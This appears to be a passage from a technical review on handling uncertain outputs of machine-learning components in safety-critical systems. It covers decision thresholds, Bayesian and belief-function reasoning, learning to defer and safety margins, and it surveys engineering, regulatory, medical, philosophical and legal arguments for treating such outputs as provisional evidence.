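The system chooses the action with the lowest expected cost. If checking is ever worthwhile, the system acts when the probability of error, 1 − p, is at most c/s, hands over when it is at least (h − c)/(1 − s), and checks in between. Suppose a check costs c = 0.05 and corrects a fraction s = 0.75 of errors, and handing over costs h = 0.2. The system then acts when p is above 0.93 and hands over when p is below 0.4. Without the check, it would have a single threshold at p = 0.8, where acting and handing over each have an expected cost of 0.2, compared with 0.1 for checking.

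The rule requires an estimate of s as well as p, and s is easy to overestimate. If a detector is right on half of the foggy images, checking has an expected loss of 0.175, slightly less than handing over. But a second image from the same camera shows the same fog, so the detector may repeat its error. If the second image corrects only a fifth of the errors, the expected loss of checking rises to 0.45. Checking is the best option for some value of p only if c is less than s times h. Here s times h is 0.04, which is less than c, so this check is never the best option. The designer has to measure s in each situation, using cases that the component got wrong.

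*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) uses two thresholds slightly differently, for yes-or-no questions. The system answers "no" when the probability of "yes" is below the lower threshold, answers "yes" when it is above the upper one, and otherwise passes the case to another decision maker. A car could use the same scheme with the probability q that a pedestrian is ahead. Suppose the loss is 1 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.2 for braking for nobody, and 0.05 for slowing down for a closer look, which settles the question. The car should then carry on when q is below 0.05, brake when q is above 0.75, and slow down otherwise.

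### From an output to a probability

To use these thresholds, the car has to turn the detector's output into a value of q. Bayes' theorem does this by multiplying the odds of a pedestrian before the output by a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(output | pedestrian) / P(output | no pedestrian).

A hypothetical pedestrian detector has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it reports a pedestrian in 5% of cases where nobody is there. Its sensitivity, or recall, is 0.65 in clear weather and 0.25 in fog. The likelihood ratio of a detection in clear weather is 0.65/0.05 = 13. If the probability of a pedestrian was 10% beforehand, the odds were 1 to 9. A detection in clear weather raises them to 13 to 9, a probability of 59%.

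| Weather | Output | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a pedestrian afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Detection | 13 | 59% |
| Clear | No detection | 0.37 | 3.9% |
| Fog | Detection | 5 | 36% |
| Fog | No detection | 0.79 | 8.1% |

With thresholds of 5% and 75%, the car carries on only when the weather is clear and the detector finds nobody. In fog, the same output barely changes the probability, so the car slows down.

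The share of correct outputs would not reveal this. In fog, the hypothetical detector is right 88% of the time because there is usually nobody there and it usually reports nobody. The calculation needs the sensitivity and false-alarm rate in each situation, as well as the probability before the output. An error in any of these carries over to the result. If fog also raised the false-alarm rate to 20%, a detection would increase the probability of a pedestrian only from 10% to 12%.

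Treating repeated outputs as independent evidence is a more dangerous mistake. If fog hides a pedestrian in the first image, it probably hides the same pedestrian in the next nine. If all the images give the same result for this reason, the probability of a pedestrian stays at 8.1% however many the camera takes. A car that assumed the errors were independent would multiply the images' likelihood ratios, lowering the probability to 4.1% after four foggy images without a detection and to 1% after ten. At 4.1% the car would carry on, and a camera can take four images in a fraction of a second, so the assumption would cancel the extra caution almost immediately. The series-based uncertainty wrapper avoids this multiplication by measuring how often the combined answer is wrong.

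### An aircraft steering by camera

A Bayesian network can represent some of these dependencies. It is a diagram in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables linked to it. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), Asaadi, Denney and Pai built one for a simulated unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading error and its distance from the centreline, and a controller steers by these estimates. The Bayesian network calculates the probability that the true distance is less than 2 metres, now and over the next two seconds.

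To estimate the probability that a taxiing aircraft is at least 2 metres off the centreline, the system combines the aircraft's earlier position with the neural network's previous estimates, which affect how the controller steers. It also uses a separate set of 280 decision trees to classify the current image, and checks whether the image is unusual. If the probability reaches 30%, the system no longer counts the taxiing as assured. It issues a command to continue, slow down or stop depending on the result.

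One version of the neural network was trained on data from clear mornings and afternoons. In overcast weather at 12:15 pm, it recognized every acceptable position but only 1% of the cases in which the aircraft was too far from the centreline. Its report that a position was acceptable therefore had a likelihood ratio of 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and provided almost no evidence that the position was acceptable. The Bayesian network recognized 99% of the violations and 80% of the acceptable positions, which gives a likelihood ratio of 80. But it also used decision trees to get information about the position from the image, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from treating the neural network's estimate as evidence.

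Asaadi and colleagues count it as an advantage that the Bayesian network returns a uniform distribution for observations unlike those used to build it. Under their decision rule this is a weakness, because the taxiing would count as assured even though the distribution gives no information about the aircraft's position. The model divides the possible positions into nine intervals, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline. If each interval is equally likely, the probability that the aircraft is outside that limit is 2/9, or 22%, which is below the rule's 30% threshold.

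### Discounting an unreliable source

The 22% comes from how the designers divided the runway, not from evidence about the aircraft. Belief-function theory (also called Dempster-Shafer theory) avoids this by representing ignorance separately. A mass function divides a total of 1 among sets of possible answers. Mass on the set of all answers means "unknown", and the theory does not divide it among the individual answers. The belief in an answer is the mass on that answer alone, and its plausibility is the total mass on all sets that contain it.

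Discounting multiplies the masses from a source by its reliability β and moves the remaining 1 − β to "unknown". *Refined modeling of sensor reliability in the belief function framework* (Mercier, Quost and Denœux, 2006) gives the example of a sensor that classifies a flying object as an airplane, a helicopter or a rocket. The sensor assigns 0.5 each to airplane and rocket. If its reliability is 0.6, the masses become 0.3 for airplane, 0.3 for rocket and 0.4 for unknown, so the plausibility of a helicopter rises from 0 to 0.4.

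Mercier and colleagues extended the method to sources whose reliability depends on the true answer. They call this contextual discounting, where "context" means the kind of object, not conditions such as the weather. Suppose the sensor is unreliable only for airplanes, with a discount rate of 0.4 (a reliability of 0.6). The sensor could then report an airplane as a rocket, so 40% of the mass on rocket moves to the set "airplane or rocket". The result is 0.5 for airplane, 0.3 for rocket and 0.2 for the set. A helicopter remains ruled out because the sensor is reliable for helicopters.

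In general, if the source's reliability is β_k when the true answer is k, the plausibility of k becomes

1 − β_k + β_k · (original plausibility of k).

*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and reliability learning* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the formula with a cardiologist who assigns 0.7 to heart disease, 0.2 to lung disease and 0.1 to unknown. The cardiologist is fully reliable for heart disease but 60% reliable for lung disease. Discounting raises the plausibility of lung disease from 0.3 to 0.58 and leaves the plausibility of heart disease at 0.8. The belief in heart disease falls from 0.7 to 0.42, because a patient with lung disease could have received the same diagnosis.

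A designer who also wants to account for the weather can use a separate set of coefficients for each situation. *Classifier fusion with contextual reliability evaluation* instead describes a method that adapts to each case, using the most similar known cases to estimate how often an object assigned to one class belongs to another. *Proposition and learning of some belief function contextual correction mechanisms* points out that contextual discounting covers a source's relevance but not its truthfulness, a limit these estimates can also help with. A sensor that regularly mistakes rockets for airplanes is informative once the designer knows about the mistake, but discounting only weakens its reports without correcting them.

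Mistaking the coefficients for error rates can give badly wrong results. For the invented detector in fog, a designer who made this mistake might enter a reliability of 0.25 when a pedestrian is present and 0.95 when nobody is. Combining a detection with the initial probability of 10% would then give 69% instead of the correct 36%. This happens because the discounted report makes a pedestrian fully plausible, as if the detector found every pedestrian rather than one in four.

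Designers can also fit the coefficients to labelled cases. Mercier and colleagues choose coefficients that bring the plausibility of the true class as close as possible to 1 and that of each other class as close as possible to 0. In an illustration with two sensors and four objects, the discount rates for airplanes were 0.24 and 0.26 when they fitted each sensor separately. When they fitted the sensors together, the rates rose to 0.45 and 0.39, and the second sensor also got a rate of 1 for helicopters, so its reports could not lower the plausibility of a helicopter. Four objects are far too few to support conclusions about the sensors, but the example shows that jointly fitted coefficients reflect how to use a sensor alongside the other one, which may differ from how reliable it is alone.

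Huang and colleagues found a similar difference in medical images. They trained a system to mark lymphomas using PET scans, which show metabolic activity, and CT scans, which show anatomy. The reliability coefficients for lymphoma were 0.996 for PET and 0.975 for CT. An ordinary network using only one kind of scan had a Dice score, a measure of overlap with the experts' markings, of 0.76 with PET and 0.54 with CT. The coefficients rank the scans correctly but differ much less than the Dice scores do. The complete system reached 0.81, compared with 0.77 for an ordinary network using both scans. A network with belief functions but no discounting reached 0.805, so the benefit of discounting is uncertain.

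Both papers combine sources by multiplying the sources' masses, which assumes that the sources are independent. If two sensors each assign 0.6 to airplane and 0.4 to unknown, the combined belief in an airplane is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. If the second sensor only repeats the first, the belief should stay at 0.6, but multiplication still gives 0.84, and with ten such sensors it gives 0.9999. Discounting each source beforehand doesn't fix this, because it adjusts for each source's own reliability, not for any dependence between sources.

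### Learning to defer

The act-check-hand-over rule assigned a fixed loss to handing over, but the person or system receiving the cases handles some better than others. Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a model accounts for the recipient's likely errors when learning which cases to pass on. In their example, a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment. A model trained only to abstain would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer. Madras and colleagues proved that the method reduces to ordinary training with a reject option when the recipient's expected loss is the same for every case.

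Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule when every error costs the same and consulting the expert is free. Let p(x) be the probability of the most likely class given the input x, and e(x) the probability that the expert is right. The system should defer when

e(x) ≥ p(x).

This is Chow's rule with a threshold that varies from case to case. A model with p = 0.6 should answer if the expert would be right half the time, and a model with p = 0.9 should defer to an expert with e = 0.97. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer (2024)* also allows for a fixed penalty for consulting the expert. If that penalty is 0.1 of an error, deferring is worthwhile only if the expert is at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the model, so the model with p = 0.9 should now answer.

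Networks can't learn this rule by directly minimizing the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Mozannar and Sontag therefore add an output for "defer" to the network's class outputs and minimize

loss = −log s_y − [expert right] · log s_defer,

where s_y is the softmax share of the true class y, s_defer is that of the extra output, and the bracket is 1 if the expert was right on the training case and 0 otherwise. The average loss for an input is lowest when each class has a share equal to its probability divided by 1 + e, and "defer" has a share of e/(1 + e). With class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and an expert who is right 70% of the time, the shares are 0.35, 0.24 and 0.41. "Defer" has the largest share, as the rule requires.

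Mozannar and Sontag show that when a classifier is too simple for the whole task, it can be a mistake to train it first, estimate the expert's reliability separately, and then compare the two, although this approach is simpler. In their example, a linear classifier has to handle two groups of cases, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. If the classifier is trained alone, its boundary is a compromise between the groups and is likely to do badly on both. Training it together with the deferral rule means it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well.

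Training a system to defer to an expert requires cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer. The system also has to estimate the expert's reliability case by case, because cases that are hard for models are often hard for people too. An expert who is right 90% of the time overall may be right on only 60% of foggy images. If the model is right on 65% of them, a system that relied on the expert's overall accuracy would defer these images and make more errors than if it had used the model's answers.

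Experts' accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly identified) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Mou and colleagues let the deferral rule depend on a case's position in the expert's work session and, in one version, on whether the expert's earlier answers were right. They simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three people who had labelled photographs. Compared with a rule that ignored time, theirs raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. The gains were similar when they replayed the people's real answers, but the smallest was within the margin of error.

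Most of the gain came from the expert's usual pattern over time, which the system had learned in training. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. That information matters more when the expert departs from the usual pattern, but the system observes the expert's accuracy only on the cases it defers. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can therefore miss an expert's recovery, and they suggest deferring a few extra cases to check for one.

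When the system defers in the setup of Madras and colleagues, the expert decides and the model's answer is not used. Treating both answers as evidence would preserve more information. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.7 on a yes-or-no question and an expert with probability 0.8. If their errors are independent, the expert's answer is right 90% of the time when the two agree and 63% of the time when they don't. The system could then order a further check only when they disagree. If both misread the same blurred image, however, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be with independent errors.

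### Fallbacks and safety margins

A moving car often has no time to consult anyone. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes ways to limit the damage from a doubtful output automatically. In the paper's example, one truck follows another at a safe distance. That distance depends on how hard the truck in front can brake, which depends on the friction between its tyres and the road. A trained model estimates this friction.

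The dangerous error is underestimating friction, because the truck in front could then stop sooner than expected. The traditional solution is to assume the highest possible friction coefficient, 1.1 in this study. At 70 km/h, that gives the truck in front a braking distance of 17.5 metres. With a coefficient of 0.8, it is 24.1 metres, so the truck behind can safely drive 6.6 metres closer.

Groß and colleagues compare two ways of using the estimate. An uncertainty supervisor passes it on if the probability that it is too low is acceptable, and otherwise replaces it with the worst case. A safety margin selector receives a probability distribution and chooses a value high enough that the risk of it being too low is acceptable. For example, if the friction follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the selector would choose 0.84 for an acceptable probability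 of one in a million. Unlike the supervisor, the selector can add a small margin to a good estimate and a large one to a poor estimate.

The acceptable probability can be fixed or vary with the situation. In the simulation, it was one in 100,000 when a driver was supervising and one in a million otherwise. The adaptive patterns used both values. The table gives the average safe distance for a controller with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds.

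| Treatment of the friction estimate | Average safe distance |
|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m |
| Add a margin based on the average uncertainty | 13.7 m |
| Supervisor, fixed limit | 12.6 m |
| Supervisor, limit by situation | 12.3 m |
| Margin selector, fixed limit | 10.6 m |
| Margin selector, limit by situation | 10.4 m |

The best pattern reduced the distance by 29%, or by 13% with a reaction time of 0.8 seconds. With the shorter reaction time, using the whole distribution instead of a single estimate saved about 2 metres, while the situation-dependent limit saved less than half a metre. Groß and colleagues also note a risk of such limits, citing the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262, which warns against dividing situations so finely that the safety requirements become too weak.

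The simulation assumed that the system has the exact distribution of the friction, including its extreme values. Real data could hardly support such an estimate. With the confidence limit that uncertainty wrappers use, showing at 99.9% confidence that the error probability in a given situation is below one in a million would take about 6.9 million independent cases from that situation without an error. In the traffic-sign study, the lowest error probability a wrapper could give was 0.72%. With that wrapper, a supervisor set to one in a million would replace every output with the worst case.

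If an error in any one of five estimates could cause an accident, the designer can divide the acceptable probability among them, because the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks, whether or not the errors are independent. With redundant sensors, the risk depends on how correlated the errors are. If two cameras each miss 75% of pedestrians in fog, the probability that both miss one is 56% if their errors are independent and 75% if they always fail together. Correlation over time also matters. A system that makes ten estimates per second makes 36,000 in an hour. If each has a one-in-a-million probability of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in that hour is 3.5% if the errors are independent, and lower if they tend to occur together. Groß and colleagues leave dependence between components and dependence over time as open problems.

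### Correcting many outputs with a few labels

Sometimes the user needs an average over many cases, such as the share of images that contain a pedestrian. Counting the detector's reports is quick but biased, and checking every image by hand is slow. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that combines many model outputs with a few verified labels to give valid confidence intervals without assumptions about the model.

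Suppose people have checked L images, and another U images have only the detector's output. Let Z be 1 if an image contains a pedestrian and 0 if not, and let g be the detector's prediction of Z. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation? (2026)* gives the estimator in this form:

estimate = λ · (average of g over the U unchecked images) + (average of Z − λg over the L checked images).

With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ = 1, it is the detector's average plus a correction for the detector's average error, which *Local Prediction-Powered Inference (2024)* calls the rectifier. For any fixed λ, the estimate is correct on average even if the detector is biased, because the expected values of the two terms in λg cancel.

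For example, suppose 11% of 200 checked images contain a pedestrian, and the detector reports a pedestrian in 13% of those images but in only 11% of 10,000 unchecked images. Pedestrians seem slightly more common in the checked images than usual, so the estimate should be below 11%. With λ = 0.5, it is 0.11 + 0.5 × (0.11 − 0.13) = 0.10.

The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the detector's outputs and the true answers. The value of λ that gives the smallest variance is

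λ = Cov(Z, g) / [Var(g) · (1 + L/U)],

and the variance is then 1 − ρ²/(1 + L/U) times that of the human labels alone. For the invented detector, with pedestrians in 10% of images, 200 labels combined with 10,000 outputs are worth about 296 labels in clear weather but only 211 in fog. A poor choice of λ can even make the estimate worse. With λ = 1 in fog, the variance is about a third higher than without the detector.

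The same method can monitor a component's reliability. If Z records whether an output was wrong and g is the error probability implied by the output's confidence score, the estimator gives the error rate without assuming that the score is calibrated. The error rate doesn't show which outputs are wrong, so it cannot replace a rule for deciding individual cases.

The checked images must be a random sample of the same cases as the unchecked ones. If people check only the images that the system declined, the correction will reflect those harder cases and be wrong for the rest. A confidence interval that treats 200 images from two drives as independent will also be too narrow, because images from the same drive are correlated. A random sample from all weather conditions corrects the overall average, but an estimate for fog needs labeled foggy images. If only 1% of the images are foggy, a sample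 of 200 will contain about two.

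## Who has defended this way of building systems, and why

Safety engineers, standards bodies, medical researchers, philosophers and legal scholars have given different reasons for not letting a component's output determine a decision on its own. Some of these reasons are better arguments for abstaining than for weighing a doubtful output with other evidence.

### Safe fail

In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) described the reject option as a machine-learning version of what engineers call safe fail, which means that a system remains safe when it fails to do its job. For example, a fuse breaks an electrical circuit when the current is too high, and a dead man's switch stops a train when the driver lets go. With the reject option, a person usually examines the rejected case.

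Varshney defines safety as reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty means the probabilities are unknown or only partly known. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training data, so it deals only with risk. It doesn't account for the possibility that conditions in use differ from those in the data, or that the data lack examples of some kinds of cases.

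An average is also less informative when a model makes few predictions. A model with a 1% error rate has an 18% chance of making at least one error when it diagnoses 20 patients, and even one error would make its error rate on those patients 5%.

Varshney also points out a weakness in the usual practice of rejecting cases when confidence is low. Most classifiers become more confident farther from the boundary between classes, even where they had no training data. Suppose a classifier's log-odds for a disease equal a measurement x, and all its training cases had values between −3 and 3. At x = 3 its confidence is 95%, and at x = 10 it is 99.995%. A threshold of 99% would reject every case within the training range and accept only cases outside it. Varshney therefore recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

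Handing over to a person takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) note in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that when a system has only milliseconds to respond, the remaining option is an automatic stop, like the one a dead man's switch triggers.

The comparison with a fuse has limits, because a circuit without current is usually harmless, but a pedestrian detector that withholds its output leaves the car moving with less information. Abstention is safe only if the rest of the system can respond safely, and stopping in a motorway lane may be more dangerous than driving on slowly.

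### Guards and a model of the world

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the traditional methods for assuring critical computer systems to machine learning. These methods require engineers to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for learned components, and they don't think testing alone can make up for the missing understanding.

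A failure that could destroy an airliner must typically have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone, at 95% confidence, would take about 3 billion hours (more than 340,000 years) without a failure, in conditions that match those in use.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore try to minimize how much a system relies on its learned components. They surround these components with guards, which are simpler systems that check what the components do and intervene if necessary. Where possible, the guards are conventional software that engineers can assure by traditional methods.

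If a component makes a dangerous error at most once in 1,000 hours, and its guard misses at most one in 1,000 of those errors, a dangerous error gets past the guard at most once in a million hours. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 hours without a dangerous error would support the first figure, and a guard that caught 3,000 errors in a row would support the second. Testing the component and guard together to support the combined figure would take about 3 million hours.

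This saving depends on testing the guard on the kinds of error the component makes in use. If half of those errors occur in fog that also prevents the guard from seeing, the guard will miss at least half of them, no matter how well it did on errors staged in clear weather. Bloomfield and Rushby recognize that a guard often needs to perceive its surroundings and may itself need machine learning to do so. To reduce dependence on any one learned component, they suggest several layers of defence, different kinds of sensor and algorithm, and narrower operating conditions.

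They also describe a way to check perception against a model of the world. The system keeps a running description of its surroundings, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and uses it to predict what its sensors should detect next. It then compares the prediction with what the sensors detect. If the error is small, the system corrects the model slightly. A large error suggests that something unexpected has happened or that perception has failed.

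For example, suppose the model places another car 30 metres ahead, with the gap closing at 5 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, it should be 29.5 metres away. If the detector now finds no car, the detector is almost certainly wrong, because a car can't vanish in a tenth of a second. A system that accepted every output as fact would delete the car from its model.

For small errors, a standard method called the Kalman filter combines the prediction with the new measurement:

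new estimate = prediction + K · (measurement − prediction),

K = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_m²),

where σ_p and σ_m are the standard deviations of the errors in the prediction and the measurement. Suppose the detector measures 28.5 metres. If both standard deviations are 0.5 metres, K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 29.0 metres. If fog raises σ_m to 1.5 metres, K falls to 0.1 and the estimate is 29.4 metres. The system needs to know how reliable the detector is in the current weather to choose the right weight.

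This kind of check can't reveal something that perception has missed. If fog hides a pedestrian, the model contains no pedestrian and predicts an empty road, which matches the detector's output. The underlying problem, according to *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), also by Bloomfield and Rushby, is that a system needs an accurate model of the world to behave safely, but in autonomous vehicles a learned perception system builds that model, and from the dependability perspective nobody can assure its accuracy.

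In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the "safe use of AI" should take priority over "safe AI", the alternative of making the learned components themselves trustworthy. They object to a shift of attention from the former to the latter, but accept that some work on the components is necessary because guards may depend on learned perception.

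### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes "knowledge limits" among its four principles of explainable AI. Under this principle, "a system only operates under conditions for which it was designed" and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output (NIST, 2021). The first condition corresponds to the scope check of an uncertainty wrapper, and the second to a confidence threshold.

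The principle doesn't set a confidence threshold, which would have to depend on the losses from errors and abstentions. It also fits abstention better than provisional evidence. If the designer treats a 36% probability of a pedestrian in fog as too little confidence for the detector to operate, the car doesn't receive the warning that would have made it slow down.

Unlike the principle, which is guidance, the European Union's AI Act is law. Article 15, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them "shall be declared in the accompanying instructions of use". The article applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I.

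Article 15 doesn't specify what accuracy is appropriate, and it leaves much of the measurement work to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. According to the non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context. But the requirement to declare accuracy doesn't mention accuracy in each situation. A provider could declare the average of 90.5% for the detector that was right on 95% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones.

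Other articles fill part of this gap. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy, so a provider who knows that fog causes errors has to mention fog. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limitations and to disregard or override its output. These three articles support treating outputs as open to correction, but none expressly requires a confidence score with each output or an option to abstain, so a system without selective prediction could comply.

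### Second opinions in medicine

In *Second opinion needed* (2021), Benjamin Kompa, Jasper Snoek and Andrew Beam argue that a medical model should estimate the uncertainty of each prediction and abstain when that uncertainty is too high. A doctor could then give a second opinion on those cases. They consider this ability necessary for safe clinical use and expect it to help healthcare workers trust such models. Their article reviews methods for estimating uncertainty, so it is better evidence that the approach is technically possible than that it benefits patients.

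In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2022), Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel discuss using an AI system to give a second opinion after the doctor in charge has given the first. They propose a "rule of disagreement". If the system agrees with the doctor, its answer can serve as the second opinion. If it disagrees, another doctor examines the case.

Suppose a doctor is right on 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses, the system is right on 85%, and their errors are independent. They agree on 78% of patients and are both wrong on 1.5%, so about 2% of the agreed diagnoses are wrong. Another doctor has to examine the remaining 22% of patients.

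The rule works less well if the doctor and the system tend to misdiagnose the same patients. If a system with the same overall accuracy misdiagnoses half of the patients whom the doctor misdiagnoses, both are wrong on 5% of patients. About 6% of the agreed diagnoses are then wrong, and only 15% of patients see another doctor. A hospital that looked only at the rate of disagreement would think this second system was better. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the doctor sees the system's answer before making a diagnosis.

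Kempt and Nagel weigh the efficiency of such systems against concerns about who is responsible for the result. A common objection is that calling an output provisional shifts responsibility to people who can't judge it. A radiologist can look at the scan again, but a clerk who receives only a credit score has nothing to compare it with. If the clerk must still approve each decision, the developer can blame the clerk for errors the clerk had no way to find.

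Under the earlier rule for choosing between acting and checking, this objection succeeds if the person has no other information and approves every output, because the check then adds work without correcting any errors. The rule of disagreement avoids this problem when the doctor uses the patient's symptoms and test results to make a separate diagnosis. Bloomfield and Rushby also see limits to what human review can contribute to assurance.

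Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, raise a related concern about cost. Complementarity means that a person assisted by an AI system makes smaller errors on average than either would alone:

L_team < min(L_person, L_AI),

where L is the average loss on a set of cases. A team can meet this condition through long deliberation and constant monitoring, in which case the design may simply move the burden of judging the output to the user. Ferrario and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the improvement together with what it costs. They also note that a team can satisfy the inequality when its results are still poor, and that an improvement on average can hide a decline for some groups of patients.

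### Abstention as suspended judgment

Philosophers distinguish between believing a claim, disbelieving it and suspending judgment about it. In *Abstaining Machine Learning*, Schuster (2024) asks which abstaining classifiers do something comparable to suspending judgment. She divides these classifiers into attached and merged systems.

In an attached system, one part predicts and a separate part, such as a threshold on the model's confidence, decides whether to abstain. For example, the predictor might label the dog in a picture "husky", and the second part then checks whether that answer is certain enough. A merged system has abstention as an additional output and learns to abstain while it learns to predict. Designers can train it on examples labelled "abstain", or leave the labels unchanged and assign a smaller loss α to abstaining than to an error.

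Schuster prefers merged systems and gives three reasons:

- **The question.** A person who suspends judgment about the breed takes an attitude to the question of what breed it is. An attached system has already answered that question and abstains in response to a different one, namely whether the answer is certain enough.
- **Autonomy.** A merged system learns which inputs call for abstention, whereas a programmer usually writes the rule for an attached one.
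- **Explanation.** A merged system can link an abstention to features of the input. An attached system can usually explain it only by pointing out that confidence was below the threshold.

She thinks merged systems trained without abstention labels come closest to suspending judgment in the ordinary sense. Training with such labels makes "abstain" one more correct answer for the system to learn.

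The evidence for the third reason includes an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, which Schuster describes. They gave random labels to 10% of the training images and added a smudge to each of those images. The network learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map showed that it relied mainly on the smudge. When they randomized the labels of all the monkey images in another test, the network abstained in response to the features of monkeys. Neither test used training examples labelled "abstain". However, the network learned where its training labels were unreliable, which isn't the same as learning which images are hard to recognize.

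Schuster's first reason is about how a system comes to abstain and has little to do with which cases it declines. As she notes, a merged system with an abstention loss of α should follow Chow's rule, and an attached system can apply the same rule with a threshold. If both had perfect probabilities and the same α, they would decline the same cases.

The other two reasons depend on what the attached part contains. A probe is separate from the model's answer, but it learns from examples which internal signals go with errors. An uncertainty wrapper is also attached, but its decision tree can provide a specific explanation, such as heavy rain combined with darkness. Schuster acknowledges that an attached part can learn its threshold, but she doesn't count this as learning a link between the input and abstention. Probes and wrappers do learn such links. Zhang and colleagues' comparison at equal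 coverage also gives designers a practical reason to keep the two parts separate, since an external threshold matched the best abstention training tested and remained adjustable.

Suspended judgment is also a poor description of provisional evidence. If a car assigns a probability of 36% to a pedestrian being present, that is neither belief nor disbelief, but the car still uses the number to choose its speed. Philosophers call such a degree of belief a credence.

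### When a reliable process is enough

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism in 2018 for computer simulations that are too complex for anyone to follow in full. It builds on process reliabilism, the philosophical theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable. On their view, a user can therefore be justified in believing a computer's output without understanding how the computer arrived at it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the individual output and includes the process's past performance, robustness tests and the expertise of its developers.

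Ferrario and colleagues extend this view to teams of people and AI systems. They treat past complementarity as one sign that a team's way of making predictions is reliable, along with others, such as stability when the AI system changes. A team can't use complementarity directly to decide whether to accept the next prediction, because calculating it requires the true answers. The paper's claims about reliability therefore concern the process as a whole, not a single use of it.

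That raises the generality problem, a well-known difficulty for reliabilism. The process that produced an output can be described more or less broadly, and its reliability depends on the description. The earlier detector's output on a foggy image comes from "running the detector", which is correct 90.5% of the time, and also from "running the detector in fog", which is correct 50% of the time. A belief based on that output seems justified under the first description and unjustified under the second. Reliabilists need a way to choose the description, and one proposal is to estimate reliability by situation.

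Computational reliabilism also suggests an objection to provisional evidence. If a process is reliable enough to justify belief, treating its outputs as provisional seems to only add delay. The objection is correct for many uses. Varshney distinguishes consequential decisions, such as medical diagnosis and prison sentencing, from low-stakes, large-scale uses, such as choosing which news story to display. He considers minimizing average loss sufficient for the low-stakes uses, because single errors do little harm and performance data are plentiful.

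How bad an error is determines when the objection no longer holds. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile only when the probability of error was above about 6.7%, so an output with 99% reliability needed no check. If an error becomes 100 times as bad and the check stays the same, the threshold falls to about 0.067%, and the same output is worth checking.

New information can also change the decision about a very reliable output. Suppose a sign classifier is right 99.9% of the time, so the odds of an error are 1 to 999. The output then conflicts with the car's map, and a conflict is 100 times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right. The odds of an error rise to 100 to 999, a probability of about 9%, and checking is worthwhile even if it takes as much effort as originally assumed. A system that had stored the output as a settled fact would have no reason to check it.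 Keeping the estimate open to revision adds very little work when nothing contradicts it.

### Machines as witnesses

Courts face a similar question when a party offers a machine's output as evidence. In *Machine Testimony* (2017), legal scholar Andrea Roth argues that some machine outputs resemble human testimony because their value depends on the credibility of their source. The law has ways to test human witnesses, including cross-examination and limits on hearsay (statements made outside the courtroom). Courts have tried to fit machine outputs into existing categories: hearsay, physical objects or methods used by a human expert. Roth finds this incoherent and thinks it gives juries too little help in judging a machine's credibility.

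Roth identifies three "black box dangers". A machine may give false information by design, its output may be unclear or imprecise, or its analysis may be unsound. An oath would address none of these, and nobody can cross-examine software as they would a person. She proposes safeguards suited to machines, such as rules for design and operation, access for the opposing party before trial, courtroom tests, jury instructions and, in some cases, a requirement for corroborating evidence.

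Access before trial matters because an error may not be visible in the output alone. In a New York murder case, two programs for analyzing mixtures of DNA, TrueAllele and STRmix, produced different conclusions from the same evidence. A jury that had heard only one result would not have known that it depended on the choice of program. The parties could investigate the disagreement because they had time and opposing interests. When a car's camera and radar disagree, there is no time to investigate and there are no opposing parties to do it, so the car's designers have to test the credibility of each source in advance.

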